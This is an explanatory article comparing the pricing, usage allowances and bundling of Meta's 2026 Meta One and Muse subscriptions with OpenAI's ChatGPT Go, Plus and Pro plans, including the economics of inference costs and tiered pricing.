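# Meta One pricing compared with rival consumer chatbot subscriptions in 2026

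## How chatbot makers charge consumers

The makers of the best-known chatbots, programs that answer requests in ordinary language, offer a free version and sell monthly subscriptions to people who want more. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT, and Google with Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, joined them only in 2026, at prices close to theirs. It still earns most of its money from advertising, which brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion of revenue in the third quarter of that year, or nearly 98 percent, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

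In May 2026 Meta announced two paid plans for its Meta AI chatbot: Meta One Plus at $7.99 a month and Meta One Premium at $19.99. It picked Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia for the first test, according to The Star's *Meta to sell AI chatbot subscriptions to offset spending* (2026).

Meta offers both plans alongside a free tier with usage limits. For example, people can make images and videos with Meta AI for free, up to a limit. Other companies use a similar structure. Above the free tier, they usually sell an entry plan, often about $8 a month in the United States, and a standard plan at about $20, the price ChatGPT Plus set in 2023. Some also sell a top plan at $100 or more for people who use the chatbot heavily. Some of these plans add better models and extra features, but much of what customers pay for is more usage. Meta's two plans have the same features, and Premium allows more use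 of them.

### Why a heavy user costs more

Each chatbot answer costs money to produce because the model has to compute it on expensive chips. Serving a web page to one more reader costs almost nothing, since the server only sends another copy of an existing page. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) bases its economic model of chatbot pricing on the cost of computing each answer, whereas older work on information goods could treat the cost of one more copy as negligible.

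Companies measure a model's work in tokens, units of text that are often part of a word. The model reads tokens (the question, any attached files and the conversation so far) and writes tokens in reply. The cost of the computing this takes is called the inference cost, and it is separate from the cost of training the model. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) uses a simple model in which the company pays one fixed amount for each token read and another for each token written. In that model, someone who asks ten times as many questions of the same kind costs the company ten times as much.

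Counting questions still understates the gap. *돈 냈는데 '사용 한도 초과?'* (최, 2026), a Korean news explainer, points out that the model goes back over the earlier conversation at each turn. If each question and answer together add 500 tokens, the model processes about 10,000 tokens at the twentieth exchange and 105,000 over the whole conversation, compared with 10,000 for twenty separate short questions. Companies can reuse some of the earlier work, which reduces the difference. Models that "reason" use still more tokens because they write out intermediate steps before they answer.

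*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) documents a fall in token prices of about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, but also reports that reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much as other models on average. These are the prices software developers pay, so they track inference cost only roughly. They suggest that heavy users haven't become cheap to serve because people now ask for work that uses many more tokens, on the models whose tokens cost the most.

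The research firm SemiAnalysis ran long coding jobs and other multi-step tasks on subscriptions from OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. It estimated that a subscriber who used a $200 ChatGPT plan to the full could cost OpenAI $14,000, according to TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026). Presumably few people come near that, and a flat monthly price depends on most subscribers using much less, since they have to cover the cost of those who use a lot.

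### Usage allowances, and why they are vague

Companies limit their losses on heavy users by setting a usage allowance, which is how much a user may ask in a given period before the chatbot slows, stops or switches to a weaker model. 최 compares it to a mobile-phone contract with a monthly data allowance. A customer who runs out can wait, switch to a lighter model, move to a bigger plan or, with some companies, buy a top-up. Google refills the Gemini allowance every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit, and Anthropic's paid plans have a similar pair of limits. Short windows help a company manage its chips. Android Authority reported that OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux gave this reason for bringing five-hour limits back to part of ChatGPT Plus in August 2026.

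It can be hard to find out how much usage a subscription includes. Meta offers Premium subscribers an "expanded monthly AI usage allowance" but gives no number. According to The Star, it also declined to share the limits with reporters, saying only that Premium provides meaningfully more than the cheaper plan. DuckDuckGo, a search company that also sells chatbot access, describes the allowance on its Pro plan as twice that on its Plus plan, so customers need to know the Plus allowance to work out the Pro one.

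Companies have difficulty promising a fixed number of messages partly because they don't know in advance how much computing a customer's requests will take. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) aims to model this problem. To set a message limit, a company would have to assume something about the length of the messages. Google therefore counts use against the allowance according to the complexity of the prompt, the features involved and the length of the chat. OpenAI publishes wide estimates for some kinds of work. For tasks run on the user's own computer, ChatGPT Plus allows roughly 5 to 45 messages in five hours with OpenAI's strongest model and 250 to 2,000 with a light one, according to 최.

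But vague usage limits also suit the seller, because a company that hasn't published a number can tighten the limit on a busy day without breaking a promise. Anthropic's *About Free Claude Usage* states that the number of messages on the free tier varies with demand. Without published limits, two $20 plans may include quite different amounts of computing, and a customer often has no way to check.

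### Why there are several plans

Some people would pay much more for a chatbot than others. A company would like to charge those people more for much the same product, which economists call price discrimination. It can't tell how much each person would pay, so it offers several plans and lets customers sort themselves by choosing one.

In an invented example, a chatbot with a free tier has ten users. Two use it heavily and would pay up to $20 a month for a large allowance, four would pay up to $8, and four would never pay. If the company sells a single plan at $20, two users buy it and monthly revenue is $40. At $8, six buy it and revenue is $48, although two of them would have paid more.

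With two plans, the company could collect $20 from each of the two heavy users and $8 from each of the other four customers, or $72 in total, but only if the heavy users don't prefer the small plan. Suppose they value the small plan at $12. Buying it for $8 leaves them $4 ahead, while buying the large plan for $20 leaves them no better off, so they choose the small plan and revenue is back to $48. To keep them on the large plan, the company can cut the large plan's price to $16, where they gain equally from either plan, and revenue comes to $64. Or it can make the small plan worse. If a tighter usage allowance cuts the small plan's value to heavy users to $9, and the other four customers use the chatbot too little to notice, the large plan can sell for $19 and revenue rises to $70.

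Inference also has a cost, assumed here to be $6 a month for a heavy user with a large allowance, $2 for a customer paying $8 and 50 cents for a free user.

| Offer | Paying users | Revenue | Inference cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plan at $20 | 2 | $40 | $16 | $24 |
| One plan at $8 | 6 | $48 | $22 | $26 |
| Large plan at $16, small plan at $8 | 6 | $64 | $22 | $42 |
| Large plan at $19, tighter small plan at $8 | 6 | $70 | $22 | $48 |

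Ji and colleagues work out the same trade-off for a whole population of customers, whose taste for quality, θ, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A small improvement to the plan meant for customer θ is worth θ to that customer, and the company can charge for it. But the improvement also makes that plan more attractive to everyone with a higher θ, a share of 1 − θ, so the company has to charge each of them a little less to keep them from switching down. The net return is θ − (1 − θ), or 2θ − 1, which is negative for the lower half of customers. In this model, a monopolist whose only revenue is subscriptions would offer those customers no useful service.

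Actual free tiers are quite useful, so something else must be paying for them. In the model, it is advertising. Companies may also offer free tiers because they hope free users will later subscribe and fear they will otherwise go to a rival, but a one-period model of a single seller leaves out these reasons. A revised version of *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, by Bergemann and colleagues, adds competitors with open-source models. In that version, competition changes both how much computing buyers get and who buys.

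The extra plan's value to a real company is harder to estimate. In *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026) use a model fitted to actual clusters of AI chips to calculate that a seller with two tiers earns 26 to 66 percent more profit than with the best single tier. But their tiers differ in speed and their buyers pay by the task, so the percentages probably don't apply to an $8 and a $20 subscription, even if offering both is still more profitable than offering one.

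### Bundles and regional prices

A bundle is several products sold together at one price. Bundling works best when customers value different parts of the package. A single price can attract both people who mainly want the chatbot and people who mainly want extra Instagram features, while separate prices might sell each group only the part it prefers. Meta's chatbot plans include its App Plus plans (Instagram Plus, Facebook Plus and WhatsApp Plus), which cost $2.99 to $3.99 each. Bought separately, the three would cost at least $8.97, more than the $7.99 plan that includes all of them and a chatbot allowance. The $7.99 price is therefore a poor measure of what Meta charges for the chatbot alone.

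Prices can also differ by country. Where incomes are lower, fewer people can spare $8 a month, so a lower price may bring in more money by attracting many more buyers. App stores let sellers set a separate price for each country or region and choose among 800 price points in each currency, according to Apple's *Manage pricing for auto-renewable subscriptions*. OpenAI's entry plan, ChatGPT Go, costs $8 in the United States and 399 rupees (about $4.50) in India, according to Zenken's *ChatGPT Usage Limits* (2026).

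Regional pricing stops working if people in rich countries can easily buy at the poor-country price. Chatbots face a further limit because inference cost doesn't fall with local wages. A software company can gain from selling one more copy for a dollar, but a chatbot company that charges $4.50 has to spend less on the subscriber's computing than it keeps of that price, or accept a loss in the hope of a later gain. The obvious way to limit that spending is to offer a smaller allowance or a weaker model.

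### How to read subscription figures

The subscriber numbers that companies announce are seldom an exact count of people. One person may pay for two chatbots or hold two subscriptions from one company, while a single Meta One plan covers all the accounts its buyer has linked. Bundles make the count more ambiguous, since a company could report the sale of a chatbot plan that includes three app plans as one subscription or as four.

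Not every subscriber pays. Many subscriptions begin with a free trial, and some people cancel before the first charge. A total that includes trials can jump after a promotion and fall a month later, so a better measure is paying subscribers, ideally those who have renewed at least once. Even that count lags slightly, because OpenAI, as is common, lets people who cancel keep their access until the end of the billing period. The count on any given day may therefore include people who have already decided to leave. The paying share, the fraction of users who pay, depends just as much on whether users are counted weekly or monthly, since the same million subscribers are a larger share of weekly users than of monthly ones.

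Multiplying subscribers by the list price overstates what a chatbot maker receives, because app stores take a commission and governments take tax. Both deductions apply to Meta One, which Meta bills through Apple's App Store or Google Play. Apple passes on 70 percent of the price during a subscriber's first year and 85 percent afterwards, minus taxes, according to its *Auto-renewable subscriptions*. In the European Union, Apple's first-year commission has been 26 percent since October 2026, PPC Land reported. Google cut its fee on renewing subscriptions to 10 percent from 30 June 2026, starting in the United States, the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom (Google, 2026). Sellers who use Google's own payment system pay another 5 percent, according to Techzine.

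| How the subscriber pays | Left of $7.99, before tax | Left of $19.99, before tax |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, first year | $5.59 | $13.99 |
| Apple in the EU, first year | $5.91 | $14.79 |
| Apple, later years | $6.79 | $16.99 |
| Google Play with Google's billing, under the new fees | $6.79 | $16.99 |

If the $7.99 also includes a 10 percent sales tax, about $5 remains from an Apple customer's first-year payment after Apple's commission, and the company must still pay for inference out of that. A company can avoid the commission by having customers pay on its own website. In the United States, apps may link to outside payment pages, and Apple for now collects nothing on those sales, though the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects a Supreme Court decision in the underlying dispute in 2027. Two companies with the same list price and number of subscribers can therefore keep noticeably different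 amounts, depending on where their customers pay.

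## Meta's paid plans from the May 2026 test to the end of the year

Meta charged for extra features in its apps before it charged for its chatbot. Earlier in 2026 it tested paid versions of Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, and on 27 May it announced a worldwide expansion of these App Plus plans. The announcement also included the two Meta AI plans, available at first in only three countries. In September Meta began selling the whole range more widely under the Meta One name, a week after it released Muse, an AI agent with its own subscriptions.

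### The May announcement and the summer tests

Naomi Gleit, Meta's head of product, presented the new subscriptions on 27 May. Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus each cost $3.99 a month, and WhatsApp Plus costs $2.99, according to BGR's *Here's What You Actually Get For Your Money*. The Keyword described all three as available worldwide from that day. But Helen Ma, Meta's head of subscriptions, described the global expansion as a plan in an interview published by The Star, so some countries probably got the subscriptions later.

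The app plans mostly give people more control over how they post and how their apps look. Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus subscribers can keep a story up for longer than 24 hours, learn more about who viewed it, and make extra lists of close friends to share with. WhatsApp Plus adds themes, ringtones and stickers, and lets subscribers pin more chats. None of these features needs a large AI model, so an additional subscriber presumably costs Meta very little.

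Gleit acknowledged that the chatbot plans and the plans for creators and businesses were both experiments. iAfrica reported that Meta would test the chatbot plans in June in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia, and that the two plans for creators and businesses would start within days in countries including Saudi Arabia, Morocco, Thailand and Bangladesh. Digital Watch's *Meta turns to subscriptions amid growing AI infrastructure costs* reported that Meta would begin testing some plans outside the European Union, which is consistent with iAfrica's list, since none of the seven countries is a member.

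Gleit said that paying users could ask Meta AI more complex questions and use it more, on phones, computers and Meta's glasses. In May, Meta suggested that the chatbot plans would gain functions for the glasses within weeks, according to MediaPost's *Meta Eyes New Subscription Ecosystem For Social, AI, Creators, Business*. Reuters' *Meta launches subscriptions with enhanced AI features* (2026) reported that in mid-September Meta was still promising to extend Meta One to the glasses "soon".

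### What the chatbot plans bought at first

Meta aimed the $7.99 plan at people who often used Meta AI to make images and videos, or who relied on it for extended reasoning. Premium offered more of both.

News reports disagreed about whether extended reasoning was exclusive to Premium. BGR described a "Deep Thinking" mode as a Premium addition, while Quartz (2026) reported that subscribers to either plan could use extended reasoning and that Premium only raised the limit. Meta's help page, last updated around the beginning of July, supports Quartz's account. Meta listed more access to its Thinking mode as a benefit of both plans, with a larger allowance on the more expensive one.

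According to the same help page, Thinking mode worked only in the Meta AI app and on the meta.ai website, a restriction the news reports left out. Someone who used Meta AI mainly in WhatsApp or Instagram would therefore have got more images and videos for the money but no extra reasoning in those apps.

Meta also limited free users by the day and paying users by the billing month. Free users who reached the daily limit could wait for it to refresh or buy a plan. Subscribers who used up their monthly allowance had to wait for the next billing month. They couldn't carry over, give away or sell unused allowance. All the profiles a subscriber had linked in Accounts Center, the settings page that connects a person's Meta accounts, shared one allowance.

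Unlike the five-hour and weekly limits that Google and Anthropic use, a monthly allowance lets a subscriber make a month's worth of videos in one weekend, which suits occasional projects. But a subscriber who does that at the start of the month may have to wait about four weeks to make more, and Meta doesn't explain whether the free daily limit still applies in the meantime. Meta also doesn't disclose the size of the allowance, so a new subscriber can't easily judge how fast to use it. The allowance limits how much any one subscriber can cost Meta in a month, but it does less than a five-hour limit to keep people from all using the chips at once.

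### What changed besides the name

Meta renamed the cheaper plan from Meta One Plus to Meta One Core during the summer. Its July help page still used the old name, but by the start of September EMARKETER's *Meta AI's paid tiers test whether ubiquity can translate into adoption* used the new one. Meta may have changed the name to prevent confusion, since it was already selling three other plans with "Plus" in their names. The price stayed at $7.99, and Premium stayed at $19.99, according to Telecompaper's *Meta updates social media subscription offers with new One, professional plans*.

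The description of the AI benefits changed more. In July Meta named two: image and video generation, and Thinking mode. By late November Thinking mode had disappeared from the descriptions of both Core and Premium and from Meta's list of its whole range. In early December Meta described Core as access to the three App Plus plans and a larger monthly allowance for "eligible AI features". Its only examples of those features were advanced models for making and editing images and videos. Meta gave the same examples for Premium, with an "expanded" allowance.

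Meta no longer advertises extended reasoning as a paid feature. It may still ration Thinking mode, since the phrase "such as" before the image and video models allows for other features, or it may have made the mode equally available to everyone. The current descriptions give a customer who wants a chatbot mainly for hard questions little reason to choose either plan. They read more like descriptions of a social media subscription that includes an image and video generator.

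| Subscription | US price per month | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Plus | $2.99 | Themes, ringtones, stickers, more pinned chats |
| Instagram Plus or Facebook Plus | $3.99 each | Longer stories, more detail on viewers, extra friend lists |
| Meta One Core | $7.99 | All three app plans and a larger AI allowance |
| Meta One Premium | $19.99 | Everything in Core, with a larger AI allowance again |
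| Creator and business plans | $14.99 to $499 | Verified badge, promotion, support, storage and AI use |
| Muse Power | $20 | More use of the Muse agent |
| Muse Maximum | $100 | Still more use of the Muse agent |

Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus cost $3.99 each, or $7.98 together. Core costs $7.99 and also includes WhatsApp Plus and the AI allowance. Anyone who wants both $3.99 plans therefore has almost no reason to buy them separately, even if they don't care about Meta AI, so a Core subscription is weak evidence that its buyer wanted to pay for a chatbot.

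Premium has the same app features as Core, so its buyers pay the extra $12 only for more AI use. The number of Premium subscribers would probably be Meta's best indicator of how many people will pay for Meta AI itself.

Some reports also credited Meta One with a benefit that it doesn't seem to have. Miller (2026), in *Meta Introduces Meta One Subscription Service for Ad-Free Experience*, wrote that subscribers could use Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp without ads from $7.99 a month. Meta doesn't list this benefit for Core, Premium or any of the more expensive plans. It would be surprising for Meta to leave it out, since many people would value ad removal more than custom app icons.

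### The September launch and where people can subscribe

Meta announced the wider launch on 15 September. The plans covered Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp and Meta AI and offered more than 50 features (The News International, *Meta launches new subscription with enhanced AI features and premium tools*, 2026). Meta kept the main functions of its apps and basic use of Meta AI free. Diaz (2026), in *This is everything the Meta One subscriptions will offer*, described the plans as "rolling out now", which left unclear how many countries had them that day.

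More than two months later, it was still unclear how widely Meta One was available. In late November, Meta's list of plans opened with a notice that Meta One was "in limited testing" and not available everywhere, but further down described it as "becoming available globally". The Premium description contained both statements, and on 4 December the Core description still had the testing notice.

The two statements can both be true if Meta is adding countries gradually and still varying what it offers in each. Meta does tell customers that their options may depend on location, account type and what it is testing. Alternatively, Meta may not have removed an old notice. It names no countries in its plan descriptions, saying only that subscribers must live where the plans are sold. People who can't see the option in their app may not have access yet.

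Meta is also inconsistent about whether people can subscribe on the web. In late November, it said in its list of plans that it was still working on web sign-up, but its descriptions of Core and Premium already included the web. Meta still describes both plans as billed through the app stores, so it probably isn't avoiding their commissions yet.

A Core subscriber must have a personal account and be at least 18, or older where the age of majority is higher. Facebook Pages and professional Instagram accounts can't use Core or Premium, so their owners are limited to the creator and business plans.

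### The plans for creators and businesses

In May, Meta began testing two professional plans, Meta One Essential at $14.99 a month and Meta One Advanced at $49.99. It later added two larger plans, Expert and Max. *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'* (Bell, 2026) reports that the whole Meta One range ran from $2.99 to $499 a month in September. The $499 plan is presumably Max.

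Essential gives a business or creator a verified badge, protection against impersonators and a page of links for an Instagram profile. It also includes the three App Plus plans and some extra AI use. Advanced adds promotion, such as a chance to appear in Facebook's feed and better placement in search. Above Advanced, customers mostly pay for larger quantities.

| | Essential | Advanced | Expert | Max |
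|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage for video projects | 3 TB | 6 TB | 15 TB | 30 TB |
| Chats with human support per month | None listed | 1 | 5 | As many as needed |
| Other people who can use the Instagram account | None listed | 4 | 8 | 30 |
| Instagram posts with clickable links per month | None listed | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| AI allowance, in Meta's words | "More" | "Even more" | "Expanded" | "Maximum" |

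The storage is for projects in Edits, Meta's video editor. Meta gives exact numbers for almost everything except AI use, which it describes only in terms such as "expanded." Customers can't tell, for example, whether Expert's "expanded" allowance is larger than Premium's.

Creators use their AI allowance mainly for images and videos, while businesses get more automatic replies from Meta Business Agent, which answers customers on WhatsApp Business at any hour. A shop that uses the agent to save staff time may be willing to pay far more than an individual who wants more pictures, which would help explain why prices for the business plans go so much higher.

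Human support may attract small businesses too. The Star notes that they have long had trouble getting help from Meta with their Facebook and Instagram pages. The paid promotion is more contentious. BGR asked whether Meta might reduce the reach of creators who don't subscribe to push them towards a plan, and found no clear answer. Even if Meta doesn't do this deliberately, space in a feed is limited, so giving subscribers more of it is likely to leave less for others.

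Meta One doesn't replace Meta Verified, Meta's older subscription for a verified badge, according to The Keyword. Meta doesn't intend its paid benefits, including those in the professional plans, for governments, politicians or other political bodies.

### Fifteen million subscriptions and trials

Reuters reported that Meta One had reached 15 million "subscriptions and trials" by 15 September. Meta's apps averaged 3.60 billion daily users earlier in the year. If every subscription and trial belonged to a different person, the total would equal about 0.4 percent of those users.

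The paying share must be lower, and how much lower depends on the number of free trials. Meta offers trials to some first-time subscribers and charges them automatically when the trial ends unless they cancel. Trials could be a large part of the total because the offer is only a few months old in many places.

The 15 million figure also combines very different products, with no separate numbers for the $2.99 WhatsApp plan, the chatbot plans or the business plans, and no breakdown by country. Most of the total probably came from the App Plus plans, which Meta had been expanding worldwide since May. The chatbot plans had started in three countries with fewer than 40 million people combined, and EMARKETER still described their availability as limited around the start of September. Even if Meta added countries during the summer, the chatbot plans would have needed very high uptake to make up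 much of the total.

EMARKETER's survey also casts doubt on demand for the chatbot. Nine in ten US internet users had heard of Meta AI, but only 28.3 percent had tried it, although Meta had put it into apps that many of them already used. People who have never tried the free version are unlikely to pay for more of it. However, the survey covers only the US and can't show how heavily people used Meta AI after trying it.

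For these reasons, the 15 million figure isn't comparable with a rival's count of paying chatbot subscribers. It is more useful as evidence that Meta can get people to try small paid extras in its apps, which it did within a few months.

### Muse and its separate plans

Muse is an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives examples such as booking travel, filling out forms and negotiating a lower bill. People message it in the Muse app or WhatsApp as they would another person. It keeps working after they close the app and contacts them when something changes or it needs their approval, such as before sending an email or buying something.

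Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud with a browser and storage for the user's data. A second system, Sentinel, controls its access to the internet. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. The agent initially used Muse Spark, one of a family of Meta models. Customers subscribe to the Muse agent, not to Muse Spark.

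Meta announced Muse on 8 September and released it in the United States the same day. It has a free tier and two paid plans, Power at $20 a month and Maximum at $100 a month, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users and that the subscriptions help cover the computing costs of the heaviest users.

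Meta gave no figure for the free allowance in its announcement. For the paid plans, Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* (2026) gives 500 million tokens a week on Power and 3 billion on Maximum, but the newspaper could not confirm either number. If they are right, Maximum offers six times as many tokens as Power for five times the price.

Even the smaller allowance, 500 million tokens a week, would cover nearly 4,800 chats of twenty exchanges, based on 최's example of about 105,000 tokens per chat. An agent uses tokens much faster. To book a trip, it may have to read dozens of web pages, decide what to do after each one and repeatedly review its earlier steps. Customers therefore can't learn much from a token allowance about how many errands Muse could run in a week.

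Muse contains no advertising, and Meta says it keeps users' conversations with the agent and the data on their virtual machines out of its ad systems. That makes the free tier harder to pay for. Wang said Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce, which could suit an agent that shops for people. Meta may also benefit from users' interactions, which it can use to train its models unless they opt out. For now, the $20 and $100 plans are Muse's most direct source of income.

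Blake (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*, reported that Muse reached Canada on 18 September, ten days after its US launch. By 10 November it was also available in Japan and Singapore. It reached the United Kingdom in late November and the European Union on 7 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU*. Users must be adults in all of these places.

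Meta's paid plans had still not launched in India in November, but unconfirmed prices had appeared of 1,799 rupees a month for Power and 8,999 for Maximum. Both are only about 5 percent below the converted US prices that Free Press Journal cites, a far smaller reduction than OpenAI gives Indian buyers of ChatGPT Go. If Meta does charge these prices, it will be aiming Muse's paid plans at people who can pay close to the American price and leaving the free tier for everyone else.

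*Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts. Reaching that total in about six weeks shows that Meta can get a new AI product to a large audience quickly, but accounts are free, and some of those people may have tried Muse once and stopped. The figure doesn't measure how many people bought Power or Maximum.

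### Why a customer might need two subscriptions

Meta sells Muse separately from Meta One and lists no Muse allowance among the benefits of Core, Premium or the professional plans. Premium and Muse Power together would cost $39.99 a month. Their prices are almost the same, so a buyer could easily confuse them, but Premium mainly provides more images and videos along with the app features, while Power provides more work by the agent.

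In October, Meta restricted its Muse Wonder Full model to subscribers of Muse Code, a separate product, according to *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* (Kanchwala, 2026). Even the largest Meta One plan therefore doesn't include every Meta model, and programmers may need another subscription.

An agent that works for hours can use far more computing than a person who makes a few pictures, so Meta would have found it hard to include Muse in a $7.99 plan without setting a very small allowance or losing money on many subscribers. Separate plans also let Meta learn what people will pay for the agent alone, something it can't easily learn about the chatbot from sales of Core.

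The separation may not last. Ma said in May that Meta hoped to sell access to AI agents alongside its plans for businesses and creators, and in September Meta promised to add "agent skills" for the same customers. Free Press Journal also cites reports that Meta may soon replace Meta AI with Muse inside WhatsApp. If that happens, Meta will have to decide whether a WhatsApp user who pays for Core gets more of the agent or must also buy a Muse plan.

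## OpenAI's ChatGPT Go, Plus and Pro

In the United States, ChatGPT Go costs $8 a month, Plus costs $20, and Pro costs $100, $200 or $500 depending on the tier. Go and Plus are within a cent of Meta's prices for Core and Premium. The $500 Pro tier is the newest, added in September 2026. OpenAI may show advertising to people on the free tier and on Go, but not to Plus or Pro subscribers.

### From one paid plan to five

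OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free product in November 2022 and has charged $20 a month for Plus since February 2023, according to *ChatGPT Pricing Timeline*, from an independent price guide. OpenAI has since replaced the models behind Plus several times without changing the price. At first, Plus was the only paid plan for individuals, whether they wanted slightly more than the free tier or used ChatGPT all day.

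OpenAI introduced a plan for heavy users first. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* (2024) announced a $200 plan on 5 December 2024 with unlimited use of o1, its smartest model at the time, and a mode in which o1 used more computing to work on hard problems. The plan was meant for researchers, engineers and others who relied on such models every day. Pro cost ten times as much as Plus, and OpenAI offered nothing in between until it added a $100 version on 9 April 2026, according to Fritz AI's *ChatGPT Pricing in 2026*.

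OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, its cheap plan, in India in August 2025. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found a price of 399 rupees a month in OpenAI's release notes from that month, a little over half of what Americans later paid. OpenAI then brought Go to 170 more countries, and on 16 January 2026 it began offering the plan everywhere ChatGPT was available, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (OpenAI, 2026). Americans could buy it from that day for $8 a month.

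OpenAI described Go as a way to give more people access to ChatGPT's popular features. Launching it in India before richer countries also made commercial sense. In a rich country, many $20 Plus subscribers might switch to an $8 plan. In India, where $20 is a much larger share of most people's income, OpenAI presumably had fewer Plus subscribers to lose for each new customer it could gain.

OpenAI later offered eligible users in India 12 months of Go for free, according to Pakistani broadcaster Samaa TV's coverage of the US launch. The offer opened on 4 November 2025, so the first people to accept it finished their free year in November 2026. OpenAI should now be finding out how many of them will pay 399 rupees to keep Go.

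### What Go still adds to the free tier

When OpenAI launched Go in the United States, it promised ten times as many messages, file uploads and images as the free tier, and a longer memory. The extra messages mattered most because, according to Fritz AI, free users in the spring got 10 messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model.

In August OpenAI stopped limiting text messages for Free and Go users, but they will still reach a limit if they attach files, make images or use voice mode, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*. Both groups also got a Think button, which gives the model more time for a hard question. Before that, only paid plans, including Go, let users choose a reasoning model by hand, according to OpenAI.

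The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* interpreted the change as an attempt to keep the number of free users growing. OpenAI could probably afford the change because it moved those users to GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family at the time. Longer use also gives OpenAI more places to show ads.

Go still cost $8 after the $500 plan appeared, according to the software company Lindy. In November, OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* listed its remaining advantages over the free tier as higher limits for images, files and data analysis, plus a longer memory. Voice limits were the same on both. Go is now mainly a plan for people who make many images or upload many documents, which makes it more like Meta's Core.

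### What each plan includes

OpenAI names its recent models by generation and size. Luna is small, Sol is larger, and Astra is the most capable. Moon (2026) reported in October, in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, that OpenAI was bringing GPT-6 to every plan, though the models differ by plan. An unofficial copy of ChatGPT's *Pricing* from mid-November lists GPT-6 Luna for free users, but not Sol or Astra. On Go, the Think button still used GPT-5.6 Luna in November.

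| Plan | US price per month | Models | Usage allowance | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Luna | Unlimited text; limits on files, images and voice | Possible |
| Go | $8 | Luna | Unlimited text; higher limits on files and images | Possible |
| Plus | $20 | Adds Sol, and Astra for agent work | Shared allowance for chat and agents | None |
| Pro 100 | $100 | Adds GPT-6 Pro | Larger than Plus | None |
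| Pro 200 | $200 | Same as Pro 100 | Larger than Pro 100 | None |
| Pro 500 | $500 | Adds the Ultrafast mode | Largest | None |

Upgrading from Go to Plus changes the product more than upgrading from free to Go. Plus subscribers get the larger models and much more use of two agents, Codex for programming and ChatGPT Work for other long tasks. They also get priority at busy times and more use of deep research, a tool that searches many sources and writes a report. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* gives no fixed number of messages, and OpenAI reserves the right to vary the limits with the state of its systems.

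Plus subscribers can also use their allowance outside ChatGPT. If they sign in to a participating tool with their ChatGPT account and approve the request, the tool draws on their paid allowance. Meta's customers can use their allowance only in Meta's own products.

In the chat window, Pro adds GPT-6 Pro, a mode that runs on Astra. Plus subscribers get Astra only inside Work and Codex, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*. The three Pro plans differ mainly in how much usage they allow.

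The one feature exclusive to the $500 Pro 500 plan is Ultrafast, which runs the best models faster. It uses up the allowance at eight times the standard rate, so an allowance that covers 80 tasks at normal speed covers 10 in Ultrafast. Subscribers who run out can continue with purchased credits, at six times the standard credit rate. People on the smaller Pro plans can't unlock Ultrafast by buying credits, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*.

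OpenAI has also added its always-on agent, Dots, to its ordinary plans, starting with Pro and extending it to Plus subscribers worldwide in early December. Meta sells its agent separately.

### How the limits moved in the autumn

OpenAI barely changed its prices in the second half of 2026, but it repeatedly changed how much usage they covered. After releasing GPT-5.6, the company removed the five-hour limits on Work and Codex, then restored them for Plus on 25 August. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Bad news* that Pro subscribers stayed exempt.

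On 10 September OpenAI stopped selling new subscriptions to its most expensive plan, which costs $200. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that demand for the new GPT-6 Astra had exceeded the company's computing capacity, even though it had 9.5 times as much computing available as in 2023. At a flat price, the heaviest users can also cost far more than they pay, as SemiAnalysis's $14,000 estimate suggests.

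The $200 Pro plan returned at the end of September with about half its former allowance, measured at the prices developers pay. OpenAI argued that cheaper models and the absence of a five-hour cap would make up for the cut (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*). It introduced the $500 plan at the same time, at its DevDay conference (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*). In *OpenAI adds $500(!) Pro subscription, nerfs its existing $200 tier*, Bonifacic (2026) wondered how soon every other AI company would do the same.

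The September version of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* let existing subscribers keep the larger allowance until 29 October. For a month, two people could pay the same $200 for different allowances, depending on when they had signed up. A Korean forum post, *ChatGPT Pro 3단계 개편 정리* (2026), pointed this out and noted that OpenAI's DevDay summary covered the Pro changes in two sentences.

By early November OpenAI had cancelled the cut. It doubled the lower Pro 200 allowance to match the old one. It also doubled the Work and Codex allowances on Pro 100 and Pro 500, but Plus subscribers got no increase.

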